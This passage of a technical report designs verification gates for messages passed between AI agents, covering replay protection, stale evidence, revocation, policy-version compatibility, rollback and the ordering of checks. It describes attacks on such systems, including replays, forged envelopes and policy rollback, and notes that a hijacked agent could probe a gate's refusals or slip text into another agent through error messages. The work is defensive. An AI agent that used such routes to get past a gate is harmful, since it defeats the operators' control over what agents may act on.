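The restart rule covers a receiver that loses its record. After a crash at 10:05, the new list is empty, so the receiver would accept a copy of a message from 10:03 at step 4. It refuses the copy at step 2 because the message is older than the new record. Some messages from before the crash may never have arrived, and their senders have to ask the signing service for new ones.

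### When a refused message uses up its nonce

PCM adds a refused message's nonce to the list if the message failed because of a false claim or an invalid grant, since a second attempt would fail for the same reason. It doesn't add the nonce if the message was misdelivered or if the receiver lacks its schema, the document that defines the message's fields. A message refused for a missing schema could pass once the receiver has that schema.

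A repeated message can also be a legitimate retry. In the design of Qiu and colleagues, the receiving server may accept a message, then lose its connection before the confirmation reaches the sender. The sender tries again and gets a repeated-nonce error. Because the outcome of its last attempt was uncertain, it treats this error as proof of delivery.

A nonce identifies a single message, so if the research agent asks its signing service to send the same payment order again, the service creates a new nonce and the gate treats the order as new. Ghosh therefore recommends a field such as a request number when an approval should work only once. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) uses a task identifier and a step number, and an honest agent carries out each step of a task at most once. If a sender signs two different messages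 for the same step, an auditor who obtains both can prove that the sender misbehaved.

### The limits of the replay proof

Ghosh proves that a PCM receiver accepts each message at most once, even if it restarts. The receiver refuses a copy at step 4 if the nonce is still in its list, at step 2 if it removed the nonce because of its age or lost it in a restart, and at step 3 if it removed the nonce to save space.

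The proof assumes that the receiver's clock never runs backwards and that a message's timestamp is not ahead of that clock when the message first arrives. The second assumption fails if, for example, the signing service's clock is 20 seconds fast and the receiver accepts a message dated 10:00:20 at 10:00:00. If the receiver then restarts without its record at 10:00:10, it will accept a copy of the message, because the timestamp is later than the restart. An operator could close this gap by also refusing messages whose timestamps fall within the clock allowance after a restart.

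The restart rule doesn't protect several copies of a receiver that have all been running for hours, so they need the shared record that Ghosh requires. Checking the record for a nonce and adding it has to be a single operation, so that two copies can't both find it missing.

Ghosh's software keeps a separate record in each process, so an operator running several copies must send all messages from one sender to the same copy. If that copy fails, its replacement needs either the old record or a new record with a new start time. Redirecting the traffic to another running copy would make replays possible.

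### Results on 50 delivery attacks

Ghosh tested PCM on 50 delivery attacks, including repeated nonces, messages for another receiver, messages outside the time window, replays after a restart and replays from below the floor. PCM accepted none of them. He compared it with a model of HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests, combined with a 300-second window and a list of nonces. The model accepted 20 of the attacks:

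- 10 replays after a restart, because it kept its nonces only in memory
- 10 replays from below the floor, because it had no floor

The result shows that those two rules matter when a receiver can lose or discard nonces. A receiver that saved every nonce to disk for the full window should catch both kinds of replay without a floor or a restart rule. The result is weaker evidence about signed web requests in general, because Ghosh built the model from the standard rather than testing a deployed product. He also chose the attacks himself, and added the replays from below the floor after his first run.

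### Genuine evidence of something no longer true

All 10 false messages that PCM accepted in Ghosh's benchmark relied on stale records. In five, the sender presented a record of software tests passing, but the code had since been changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender presented the record of a file's first version after an agent had written a second.

Every record was genuine, and the events had happened as described. A PCM claim states only that an event took place, so the verifier was correct to accept these claims as proven. Ghosh had acknowledged this limit in the specification before the benchmark, but he still counted the messages as lies because a receiver would take them as statements about the present.

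Correct source labels don't prevent this. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), which studies notes that agents inherit from earlier work, treats a note as stale when the current record withdraws what the note states. Such a note still links correctly to its original source. Likewise, if the supplier replaces the 48,200-euro offer with one for 49,900 euros, the old quote is still correctly labelled as coming from the first email.

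It therefore makes sense to record strength of evidence and staleness separately. *EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, gives each fact one value for how well the evidence supports it and another for whether its source has changed. If an answer depends on any stale fact, the system withholds it and lists the sources to recheck. A gate could likewise list the stale sources, so that the research agent can reread the supplier's emails.

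Relying on the receiving model to notice stale information is risky. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and memory systems on 400 scenarios in which new evidence contradicted an earlier belief. The best model scored 55.2% overall on questions that tested whether it recognised the outdated belief, rejected requests that assumed it, and acted on the new information. The scenarios covered everyday topics in a user's long-term memory, so the score doesn't directly predict how models would handle a supplier quote. But models often failed to act on newer evidence even when they had retrieved it, and a model that receives only the old quote doesn't have that evidence.

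### Remedies for stale evidence

| Remedy | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the age of the oldest evidence | Changes within the limit | Refuses old evidence that is still true |
| Compare digests with the current object | A newer document that replaces an unchanged one | The receiver needs the current object |
| Ask the source again | Changes after the answer | A request, a delay and a source that is online |
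| Include all later records | Events outside the recorded session | About 1 KB for each later record |

An age limit is the easiest to add. Ghosh recommends measuring from the oldest record in the evidence to the message's timestamp, because a sender can always attach a newer record to make the evidence look recent. Both times come from the signing service, so the result doesn't depend on the receiver's clock. With a five-minute limit, the gate would still accept a test pass from 10:00 in a message signed at 10:04, even if the tests had failed at 10:03. A shorter limit catches more changes but forces agents to repeat slow tests whose results are still valid.

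If the time of the object's last change is available, the receiver can use it as the cutoff instead of a fixed age limit. For example, an agent about to merge code could reject any test result from before the latest edit. It would then not reject an old result if the code hadn't changed since the test.

Comparing digests works when the receiver has the object itself. For a file, the receiver hashes the current bytes and compares the result with the digest in the claim. This catches the five messages about overwritten files, but the receiver has to read and hash each file. For tests, Ghosh proposes that the program running them record the exact version of the code, so that the receiver can compare it with the version it is about to merge.

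This method would not detect that the supplier's first email is out of date. That email never changes, so its digest still matches after the second one arrives. The gate would have to check the mail system for a newer offer.

Asking the source again is the most direct way to check whether a payload is stale. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, finding a correction always takes one request, but the agents can make only a limited number of requests, so they may miss corrections they never look for. Real sources can also be slow or offline, and a gate that fails closed will then refuse the payload. The writing agent's gate may not have permission to read the finance system or the mailbox, so a connector may have to check them for it.

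A query also adds an input to the gate. The surrounding code should obtain a signed answer with a time and a record version, then pass it to the gate and store it for audits. Version numbers keep the comparison simple. If the envelope refers to version 7 of the finance record and the connector reports version 8, the gate refuses the quote. PACE, by Li and colleagues, similarly refuses a tool call that depends on a resource the system can neither copy nor identify by version.

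Ghosh has also designed a way for the sender to prove that nothing relevant happened later in the same session. The signing service would put the number and hash of the session's latest record in the message, and the sender would have to include every record from the claimed event onwards. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so the sender couldn't leave out a failed test. Twenty later records would add about 20 KB to a message that is otherwise 4 to 6 KB. The method wouldn't detect a test that failed in another session or a file that another program changed.

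A payload that was current when the gate accepted it can become stale before the agent acts. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on, sending later updates about those sources to whoever made the decision, and checking when each change takes effect. If the supplier raised the price after the writing agent finished its proposal, the mail connector could use this record to find the proposal and flag it. The recommendation is based on tests with artificial streams of decisions, and it helps only if someone recorded the right dependencies.

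### Revocation before expiry

An operator sometimes needs to withdraw a permission before it expires, for instance when the auditing agent loses its access to the finance record. Ghosh's protocol has no way to do this, so his signing service limits grants approved by a person to 24 hours. Dalugoda also relies on short lifetimes, which let a receiver check a token without a network connection. He contrasts this with the Intent Provenance Protocol, in which agents consult a central registry before every action. The registry can stop an agent sooner, but every action then depends on reaching it.

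A signed revocation list is a compromise. The operator regularly publishes a list of withdrawn permissions and keys, and each gate keeps a copy. The gate refuses anything on the list, and also refuses to use a list that is too old:

`now − list time ≤ maximum age`

Suppose the maximum age is five minutes and the gate's latest list is from 10:08. The gate can use that list for a quote that arrives at 10:12, but for one that arrives at 10:14 it has to get a new list or refuse the payload. Without this limit, an attacker could keep a revoked permission in effect by blocking the gate's downloads. The gate should also reject any list older than the one it already has, and log which list it used for each verdict so that an auditor can repeat the check.

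The right maximum age depends on how much harm an agent could do before the gate learns of a revocation. *VERA* (2026), which studies revocation across organisations, suggests estimating the number of actions that could still go through:

`actions = rate × (lifetime of the stored information + time for the news to spread)`

An agent that makes 10 payments a minute could make up to 60 after a revocation if the gate keeps its revocation list for five minutes and a new list takes another minute to arrive. Cutting the list's maximum age to one minute reduces this to 20. But if the list server fails, the gate starts refusing payloads after one minute instead of five.

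Some systems make permissions lapse unless someone renews them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the authority of the agents below it ends within a known time. The receiver does not need a revocation notice, but a network failure can cut off honest agents.

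A leaked signing key needs stricter treatment than a withdrawn permission. The thief can put any timestamp on a message, so a gate can't safely accept a message just because it is dated before the leak. Ghosh has the receiver remove the key, which invalidates everything signed with it, and treat whatever it accepted since the leak as unverified. Honest senders then have to request new messages under a new key. In a planned key change, Dalugoda keeps verifying with the old key until all the tokens signed with it have expired.

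## Checking that the policy versions are compatible

A revocation list withdraws individual permissions and keys. When the operator changes the policy itself, payloads released under the old version may still be on their way to agents that now follow the new one.

Suppose the research agent signs the supplier quote at 10:00 under version 3.2. At 10:02, version 3.4 comes into force, which no longer allows external quotes to reach the writing agent. The quote arrives at 10:05 with a matching digest, a valid signature, complete labels and ten minutes left before it expires. It also passes the recipient check, which uses the list of permitted recipients in the email's source label. The mail connector wrote that list under version 3.2, but under 3.4 it would have listed only the auditing agent. To catch the problem, the gate has to check which policy version the connector used to write the label.

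The receiver can also have an outdated policy. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes "version drift", in which updates reach some agents late and those agents still honour permissions that the operator has withdrawn. A gate still running 3.2 at 10:05 would accept the quote, and comparing versions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the sender and receiver would both have the old one.

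### Naming a version by its digest

Two policies with the same version number can contain different rules. Two organisations can each have a version 3.2, and an administrator can edit a rule without changing the number. AgentTeamsModule's *handoff_payloads*, a software module that checks handoffs between agents, has the same weakness with schemas. It compares only the identifiers of the sender's and receiver's schemas, so it would miss an edit that left the identifier unchanged.

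A digest of the policy's text changes whenever the text does. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents publish versioned policies for the agents that call them. Each policy document has a field for this digest. Since a digest can't cover itself, the publisher sets that field to an empty string before hashing.

Many policies consist of several files. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, gives a procedure for hashing them:

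1. Hash the exact bytes of each file.
2. List the file names and digests in order of name, along with the name of the policy engine.
3. Put the list into canonical form and hash it.

Farley forbids joining the files before hashing, because "ab" and "c" would then give the same result as "a" and "bc". The publisher can put the files at a web address that contains the digest, so anyone can download them and recompute the digest. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Its August 2026 revision expires on 2 March 2027. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, listed the previous revision without any consensus behind it.

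The digest also has to cover more than the rules. PACE, by Li and colleagues, advances the policy's version counter after any change to the rules, the schemas, the granted permissions or the code that connects the system to its tools. For the supplier quote, the digest should cover the settings that tell the mail connector which recipients to list. Otherwise, versions 3.2 and 3.4 could have the same digest even though they treat the email differently.

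A policy version that covers more information also causes more mismatches, many of them irrelevant to a given payload. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore uses two counters. One advances when an agent's actual authority changes. The other tracks supporting information, and the system checks this counter only for actions that depend on that information.

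Neither a digest nor a version number shows how a policy's meaning has changed. The digest changes whether the publisher fixes a spelling mistake in a comment or removes a limit on payments. Under semantic versioning, the numbering convention that *Anumati* uses, an incompatible change should raise the first number. A publisher who followed the convention would have called the new policy 4.0, but nothing stops a publisher from calling it 3.4. *P56a Policy Snapshot Digest Visibility* (2026), a plan for adding policy digests to records of tool calls, does not claim that the policy was correct or that anyone had approved it.

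### Three ways to handle a mismatch

When the digest in the envelope differs from the digest of the gate's own policy, the gate can follow one of three rules:

| Rule | What the gate stores | What can go wrong at a changeover | Valid payloads lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an exact match | The digest of its current policy | The gate refuses everything signed under the old version | All old payloads that the new version would accept |
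| Use a signed compatibility table | The current digest and the publisher's latest table | The table arrives late or contains a mistake | Those in classes the publisher hasn't listed |
| Evaluate the payload again | The current policy, plus the facts in the envelope | The new rules need a fact that the old envelope lacks | Those with missing facts |

Checking for an exact match takes only one comparison and no judgement about meaning. *Who May Release, Who Must Repair* (2026) tested a similar rule for personalised services, using 504 generated cases in which a receipt referred to version 2 of a resource but the permission covered only version 1. The system safely withheld delivery in all 504, but a system that refused every payload would get the same result on such a test.

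Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, use a score that exposes this problem. They pair a prohibited use of some information with an authorised use that the task requires:

`C = (1 − D) × A`

D is 1 if the prohibited use goes ahead, and A is 1 if the authorised use is completed. A gate that blocks both uses has D = 0 and A = 0, so it scores zero.

Requiring an exact match can block many acceptable payloads, as an invented example shows. Agents make 20 handoffs a minute. Half of the agents switch from 3.2 to 3.4 at 10:02, and the rest switch 30 minutes later. If agents pair up at random, about 300 of the 600 handoffs in that half hour are between agents with different versions. In 150 of these, the sender follows 3.4, which differs from 3.2 only in being stricter, so the payloads are acceptable under both. In the other 150, the sender follows 3.2, and 15 of the payloads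 are external quotes for the writing agent. Agents that require an exact match refuse all 300 payloads to stop those 15.

A compatibility table avoids most of these losses. Each entry gives the digest of the policy version the payload was made under, the digest of the current version, the class of payloads covered and an expiry time for the entry. For example, the table for version 3.4 could list payloads made entirely from internal sources under 3.2, but omit those with external quotes. The gate works out a payload's class from its source labels and refuses any combination that isn't listed. The policy's publisher has to sign the table, since a sender could otherwise declare its own outdated rules compatible. If payloads expire quickly, the table needs entries for only the last one or two versions.

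To evaluate the payload again, the gate ignores the recipient list written under 3.2 and computes a new one from the label's other fields. Under 3.4, an email from an external supplier may go only to the auditing agent, while the finance record may still go only to the writing agent:

`{auditing} ∩ {writing} = ∅`

No agent may receive the combined quote any more, so the gate refuses it. The research agent can still send the writing agent a payload based on the finance record alone. If version 3.4 also required the supplier's country, and labels made under version 3.2 lacked that field, the gate would have to refuse even payloads that the new rules might allow.

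The gate must not accept the sender's earlier approval in place of this evaluation. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) warns about components relying on a favourable policy result after the governing version has changed. In their work on industrial agents, Wang and colleagues keep past acceptances on record but re-evaluate each one when something it depends on changes.

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) compares strict refusal with re-evaluation for changes that agents make to a database. When the inputs to 20% of transactions changed before the transactions finished, the strict version refused all of those and completed 80.1% of the total. The re-evaluation version checked each affected change again under the current data and policy, and completed those that were still acceptable. The test produced no invalid changes. It supports the general approach, but it varied the inputs rather than the policy,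 so it doesn't show how many payloads re-evaluation would save after a policy update.

Re-evaluation is the best default when the labels contain all the facts the rules need. The table is useful when they don't, for instance when the old decision relied on data that the receiver can't see. An exact match makes sense for payment orders, where wrongly accepting a payload does far more harm than requesting a new one.

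### What compatible means

To fill in the table, the publisher needs a precise test. An old version is compatible with a new one, for a class K of payloads, if the new version accepts everything in K that the old one accepts:

`for every x in K:  old accepts x  ⇒  new accepts x`

Here x includes everything the policy considers, such as the labels, the recipient and the purpose. Version 3.2 is compatible with version 3.4 if K is the set of payloads from internal sources, but not if K is the set of all payloads, because the supplier quote is a counterexample.

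Compatibility can hold in one direction only. If 3.4 only adds a ban, 3.2 accepts everything that 3.4 accepts, so payloads made under 3.4 are safe to use under 3.2, but payloads made under 3.2 may not be safe to use under 3.4. If 3.2 is compatible with 3.3 for some class, and 3.3 with 3.4, then 3.2 is compatible with 3.4 for that class. If either step fails, 3.2 may still be compatible with 3.4, because 3.4 may allow something that 3.3 had banned.

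Loosening a rule usually preserves compatibility, but not always when the policy depends on earlier actions. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for such policies, describes a dated licence that the operator widens to cover more kinds of action. The number of permitted sequences of at most two actions rose from 11 to 15, but one of the original 11 was no longer permitted. The policy gave dated rights priority over others, and widening the licence changed how that priority applied to that sequence. Agenra's checker refused to certify the change.

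Raising a simple quota caused no such problem. One real software change let users send ten free messages instead of five. With two chats to choose from at each step, the old policy permitted 63 sequences, counting the empty one:

`1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63`

All 63 were among the 2,047 that the new policy permitted.

The definition also assumes that a label means the same thing under both versions. Suppose "internal" covers only employees under 3.2 but also includes contractors under 3.4. Identical rules could then treat the same person's document differently. *Anumati* requires a publisher to give a policy statement a new identifier whenever its meaning changes, so that software can detect which statements must be compared again.

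### When a tool can prove compatibility

For some policy languages, a solver can search for a payload in the class that the old version accepts and the new one refuses. The Cedar compiler described earlier translates rules into the logical formulas that this search requires. If the solver finds such a payload, the publisher can see what would break. If it proves that none exists, the publisher can safely add the entry to the table.

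The proof covers only what the formulas include, so it would not cover a change to the mail connector's code, even one that changed every label. Cedar rules suit this method because they have no loops and can't fetch outside data. A Rego rule that downloads a web page is much harder to analyse, and a rule that uses a language model to decide whether a text is confidential has no fixed formula. Both policy versions also need the same description of the possible inputs.

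No solver is necessary when a policy is just a list of required checks. Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, use such lists, which they call profiles, to examine the stored evidence about a message after a dispute. They prove that if one profile requires every check in another, any evidence that passes the first also passes the second:

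`checks(new) ⊆ checks(old)  ⇒  new accepts everything old accepts`

The proof assumes that the keys, the inputs and the definition of each check stay the same. In a simulated healthcare workflow, the researchers corrected a check in their own verifier so that an insurance claim had to contain a signed reference to the exact medical result behind it. With the same profiles, the old verifier had accepted claims without that reference in all 50 test runs, and the corrected one rejected them in all 50. A policy's publisher should therefore treat a new version of the verifier like a new version of the policy.

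Without a proof of compatibility, the publisher can test the new policy on stored cases before activating it. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends listing the cases that the new version would newly allow, newly deny or newly send for review. Any newly denied payload shows that the versions are incompatible, but they may be incompatible even if the list is empty, because the stored cases may not include the one that breaks. Policy edits can easily introduce such breaks. When *Agenra* tested 67 systematic edits to policies, 24 blocked legitimate work and 7 permitted too much, including two that did both. The edits were artificial, so these rates don't apply to careful changes made by people.

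### Rolling back a policy

A digest doesn't show which of two versions is newer, so a policy also needs a number that only increases. A whole number is safest, because a program that sorts version names as text puts 3.10 before 3.9.

Without such a number, an attacker who controls the gate's downloads could give it an old policy that the publisher had signed. At 10:30, for example, the attacker could supply a copy of 3.2, and its signature would verify. To prevent this, the gate keeps a lowest acceptable version and refuses any policy with a lower number. It must save this minimum to disk so that it survives a restart. The operator can also set a minimum for envelopes, for instance after discovering that 3.3 had let confidential files through. The gate then refuses payloads made under 3.3 even if an older compatibility table accepts them.

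An operator may want to return to earlier rules, for example if version 3.4 turns out to block urgent orders. Lowering the minimum version to 3.2 would restore those rules, but it would also let an attacker bring back 3.3. The publisher should instead reissue the text of 3.2 as version 3.5, so the minimum never has to be lowered.

Whether the restored policy gets a new digest depends on what is hashed. In *Anumati*, the hashed document includes the version number, so version 3.5 gets a new digest. Farley's procedure hashes only the engine's name and the files, so the restored files have the same digest as before unless one of them contains the version number. Including the version number in the hash lets an auditor tell two editions apart by digest alone.

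A minimum version doesn't help if the gate never receives notice of version 3.4. As with revocation lists, the publisher can regularly sign a dated statement of the current version, and the gate can reject a statement that is too old. A validly signed envelope with a higher policy version than the gate's own is also a reason to fetch the new policy before deciding.

### Payloads in transit during an update

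The quote signed at 10:00 was in transit when the policy changed at 10:02. Payloads in this example are valid for 15 minutes, and the gate allows 30 seconds for clock differences, so nothing signed under 3.2 before the change can pass the expiry check after 10:17:30. A compatibility entry for 3.2 can expire then. Operators have to keep the entries longer if payloads are valid for longer.

If the new version loosens the rules, the operator should update receivers first. Otherwise updated senders will release payloads that the remaining receivers refuse. If it tightens the rules, the order depends on how urgent the change is:

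- Updating the senders first stops new external quotes at once. Receivers can switch at 10:17:30 without refusing any valid payload, but the writing agent may receive old quotes until then.
- Updating the receivers first enforces the ban at once, but senders that still follow 3.2 will keep producing quotes that the gate refuses.

The first order suits a routine change, and the second suits a response to an attack.

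*When AI Agents Commit* describes another option, in which part of its own system waits for all work under the old version to finish before switching to the new one. This works when a single system can track everything in progress. It is less practical for messages between organisations, where a quote may be waiting in an offline agent's inbox.

The publisher can announce a policy change in advance by giving the new policy an effective date. *VeriWeave Govern* keeps that date separate from the date when the rule became available, because a gate may download a policy well before it applies. The gate should choose its policy using its recorded clock reading. AgentTeamsModule, for example, only warned about handoffs without a declared schema until 1 July 2026, and has treated them as serious errors since. The check can take the date as an input, so a test can reproduce the result for any day.

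A payload can also contain labels from several policy versions. If the mail connector labels the supplier's email at 10:01 and the research agent signs the quote at 10:03, the label comes from version 3.2 and the envelope from 3.4. A gate that compared only the envelope's version would miss the old label, so each source record needs its own policy digest. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives a related example about permission for an agent's actions, in which every claim is authentic and current but the claims are incompatible, and only a check of the whole set rejects them.

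Finally, the policy can change after the gate has accepted a payload. For example, a payment agent might accept an order under version 3.2 at 10:01, but the policy changes to 3.4 before it pays at 10:03. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* requires the relevant versions to be current when the action takes effect, so the agent would need to compare them again just before paying.

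### Choosing the version for an audit

An auditor who examines the quote a year later usually wants to know whether the gate decided correctly at the time, not whether today's policy would accept the quote. *VeriWeave Govern* therefore reruns an old request with the old policy's digest and uses the current policy only for live requests. Farley similarly says that someone relying on a signed record of a decision as current permission must check that its policy is still in force, and should normally reject a record more than 24 hours old. An auditor should report the record's age but not reject it for being old.

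Ordinary logs are not enough to check policy versions. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, points out that a log can record a refund without recording which version of the policy permitted it.

Two other Internet-Drafts tie a decision to its policy. Hopley (2026), in *Self-Verifiable Retention Chain for Payment Receipts*, hashes the policy and then hashes the result together with a reference to the payment record:

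`policy_ref = SHA-256(canonical(policy))`

`bound_ref = SHA-256(canonical({policy_ref, subject_ref}))`

An auditor with the record and the policy text can recompute both values. If the auditor uses policy version 3.4 for a payment made under 3.2, the second value won't match. Anyone can compute these digests, so the auditor also needs a signature over the result. Hopley treats that signature as a separate check. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) has the approver sign the action's digest, the policy reference, the intended audience and the validity period together. Both documents are individual drafts, not standards. Hopley's expires on 25 December 2026 and Schrock's on 17 February 2027.

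A correct signature on a record doesn't show that the auditor is applying the right policy. Alshammari and Bahsi treat the choice of policy as a trust assumption. The organisations have to agree on the policy for each event and keep its text, its version and its link to that event. An authorised reviewer then gives the verifier the matching profile. The verifier can't detect a wrong choice by itself. Their prototype reads the profile from four settings, and if the reviewer leaves one unset, the requirement it controls is switched off. A log can preserve the settings that applied when the message was sent, but the verifier doesn't compare them with the reviewer's.

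In one test, Alshammari and Bahsi took proof of delegated authority from one message and attached it to another, in ten different cases. The four profiles that checked delegated authority rejected every case, and the profile without that check accepted all ten. Its verdicts were correct by its own rules, but they didn't show that anyone had authorised the messages. The researchers state that passing a weaker profile does not establish compliance with the policy the parties originally agreed on. A reviewer may be tempted to choose a weaker profile for speed, since leaving out the checkpoint log check cut the median verification time from 930 to 352 milliseconds.

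If the signed envelope includes the policy's digest, an auditor can fetch the text of version 3.2, confirm that it matches the digest, and refuse to run the check with any other version. But the envelope shows only which version the sender used. To establish that version 3.2 was in force at 10:00, the auditor needs evidence from someone other than the sender, such as a list signed by the publisher that gives each version and the time it took effect.

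## Combining the five checks into one decision

The gate below runs all five checks on the same envelope. Some checks depend on others. For example, the recipient check takes its lists from the source labels, so the gate has to check the labels first. The names in capitals are reason codes, fixed strings that identify the cause of a refusal so that other programs can act on it.

```
gate(payload, envelope, keys, policy, time, accepted):

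1. Size and parse
   if the envelope or payload exceeds its size limit: refuse (TOO_LARGE)
   parse the envelope strictly
   if that fails, or a field is missing or unknown: refuse (MALFORMED)

2. Signature
   look up the key registered for the sender
   if there is none, or the signature fails: refuse (BAD_SIGNATURE)

3. Digest
   produce the payload's canonical bytes and hash them
   if that fails: refuse (MALFORMED)
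   if the digest differs from the envelope's: refuse (DIGEST_MISMATCH)

4. Addressee
   if the envelope names another recipient: refuse (WRONG_ADDRESSEE)

5. Expiry and replay
   if the time is outside the validity period: add EXPIRED or TOO_EARLY
   if the record already holds this sender's nonce: add REPEATED

6. Policy version
   if the envelope or a source record has a version below the minimum:
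       add POLICY_TOO_OLD
   mark each source record whose policy is neither the gate's own
       nor in the compatibility table

7. Source labels
   run the source-label check
   if it fails: add its reason, such as LABEL_MISSING or LABEL_RAISED

8. Recipient policy (only if step 7 passed)
   compute a new recipient list for each marked source
   if a label lacks a fact that this requires: add FACT_MISSING
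   otherwise, intersect the lists of all the sources
       if this agent may not use the payload for its current purpose:
           add POLICY_CHANGED if the old lists and rules allowed it
           otherwise add RECIPIENT_BARRED

9. Verdict
   if there are no reasons: accept
   otherwise: refuse, with all the reasons
```

If any step can't finish, for instance because the revocation list is too old, the gate refuses the payload with the code INCOMPLETE. Step 8 always applies the gate's own policy, whichever version the sender used.

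### Why the order matters

A payload must pass every check, so reordering them wouldn't turn a refusal into an acceptance, as long as each check has the inputs it needs. The order does affect how much work a forged message causes, which reasons the gate reports and what it records.

The gate checks the signature early because a relay could have written any field that the later steps read. If it checked expiry first, a forged envelope with an old date would produce the code EXPIRED. The research agent would send a fresh copy, and nobody would look for the forger.

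Parsing has to come before the signature check, so the parser must handle input from anyone. Size limits keep that work small and restrict what a hijacked agent with a valid signature can demand. Ghosh allows at most eight claims and eight grants in a PCM message, and at most 16 log records for each claim, so a verifier never has to check more than 128 log records for one message.

The gate checks the recipient before it records the message's nonce. Suppose the writing and auditing agents' gates share one record of accepted messages, and the orchestrator mistakenly sends the auditing agent a copy of the quote meant for the writing agent. If the copy arrived first and the auditing agent's gate recorded the nonce before checking the recipient, the writing agent's gate would reject the original as a repeat.

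Passing step 4 shows that the message is genuine and meant for this agent, so the gate then collects every reason for rejection instead of stopping at the first. If a quote is both expired and missing a label, the sender can fix both problems at once. PCM's verifier also stops at once if the signature fails, and otherwise runs its remaining checks and reports each result.

### Four published orders

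| Design | Order of its checks |
|---|---|
| PCM | Parsing and format, signature, schema, recipient, replay, grants, claims |
| HDP | Protocol version, expiry, issuer's signature, gaps between hops, hop signatures, hop limit, session |
| VST | Envelope, body against its schema, admission to a transaction |
| Industrial agents | Current version of the target, scope of the permission, duplicates |

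PCM's order is closest to the gate's, but PCM stores the nonce before it checks grants and claims. A handoff gate should store nonces only for payloads it accepts, because it may refuse an envelope that would pass a minute later, once a newer revocation list arrives. ZeroGate, Wang's system for approving an agent's actions, follows the same rule.

HDP checks the expiry before the signature, probably because comparing two times takes much less computation than verifying a signature. This order is safe because the issuer's signature covers the expiry time, so a token whose expiry had been extended by an attacker would fail the signature check. The drawback is the misleading reason described above. HDP can leave the session check until last because, as Dalugoda specifies it, the verifier keeps no record of used tokens, so a token for another session can't be marked as used before it is rejected.

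VST has no signature step. Li and colleagues designed it for agents that communicate through one gateway, which generates the identity fields itself, and they don't claim that their log would reveal tampering. The gateway still checks the recipient early. It rejects a forecast addressed to an evaluating agent before storing it, so the forecast can't influence how that agent judges the result.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang et al.) puts the duplicate check last and treats the order as a safety requirement. In its design, a request that repeats an earlier one can reuse its result, so if the duplicate check came first, an agent could get a result that it no longer had permission to request. The handoff gate refuses every duplicate, so it can run this check earlier.

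### Two verdicts or three

The gate needs only two verdicts because the receiving agent either gets the payload or doesn't. PCM adds a third, "accept-unproven", for messages that fail no check but include a claim supported only by the sender's word. In one of Ghosh's demonstrations, an agent requests a refund with a valid grant and a proven approval, but also claims without evidence that the software tests passed. The verifier returns "accept-unproven", and the receiver should treat the claim about the tests as testimony.

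The third verdict separates missing evidence from bad evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the verifier marked all of them "accept-unproven". A receiver that needs more certainty can turn on a strict mode, which rejects any message that doesn't prove every type of claim its schema requires.

The receiving system may treat "accept-unproven" as an ordinary acceptance. Ghosh's standalone verifier reduces this risk by returning exit code 0 only for "accept" and 3 for "accept-unproven", so a script that checks only for success will refuse both unproven and rejected messages. In the supplier quote, the verification status in each label gives similar information about individual claims. The gate can accept the quote while the policy keeps an unverified price out of payment orders.

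ZeroGate and the industrial framework also have a third outcome, but theirs stops the action from going ahead. ZeroGate returns "execute", "review" or "deny", and "review" calls for fresh evidence or another decision. Wang and colleagues use "hold" when a required fact is missing and "reject" when reliable facts confirm a violation. Their rule for combining results is:

- If there is a confirmed violation, reject, even if other facts are still missing.
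- If there are only missing facts, hold.
- If there are neither, accept when the other conditions for that decision are met.

A held request can continue once someone supplies the missing fact. The handoff gate makes the same distinction through its reason codes. If it gives the code INCOMPLETE when it refuses an envelope, it may accept the same envelope later.

### Which refusals the sender can repair

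| Reason codes | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| TOO_LARGE, MALFORMED | The sender's software produced an invalid message | The sender splits or rebuilds it; a developer fixes repeated failures |
| EXPIRED, LABEL_MISSING, LABEL_RAISED, FACT_MISSING | A delay or an incorrect envelope | The sender corrects the envelope and resends it with a new nonce |
| POLICY_TOO_OLD, POLICY_CHANGED | The rules changed | The sender prepares a payload under the current policy |
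| TOO_EARLY, INCOMPLETE | A clock error, or a service the gate couldn't reach | The receiver tries the same envelope again |
| REPEATED | A retry or a replay | None, if the first copy arrived safely |
| WRONG_ADDRESSEE | A routing mistake | The operator corrects the route |
| BAD_SIGNATURE, DIGEST_MISMATCH | Tampering, a faulty relay or a wrong key | A person investigates |
| RECIPIENT_BARRED | The policy doesn't allow this use | A person with authority over the source decides whether to release it |

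Resending can still help after a digest mismatch, especially by another route, but a person has to find out what changed the payload. An operator should also limit automatic corrections, because a hijacked agent could otherwise keep adjusting its labels and learn from each refusal what the gate will accept.

If the signature fails, the gate can't identify the sender, so it should report the failure to the operator rather than reply to the agent named in the envelope. Replies to authenticated senders should contain only the codes and fixed explanations. If the gate quoted part of a refused payload, an attacker could use the error message to get text into the sending agent's model. PCM uses fixed sentences to prevent this. For example, if a sender writes a network address in a form that different programs interpret differently, the verifier returns instructions for rewriting it.

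### Six envelopes for one quote

The table shows the result for the supplier quote and five faulty versions of it. Unless noted otherwise, the quote arrives at the writing agent's gate at 10:05 and the gate follows policy 3.2.

| Case | What differs | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Nothing | Accept | The writing agent reads the quote |
| Integrity | A relay changed 48,200 to 42,800 | Refuse at step 3: DIGEST_MISMATCH | A person investigates the relay |
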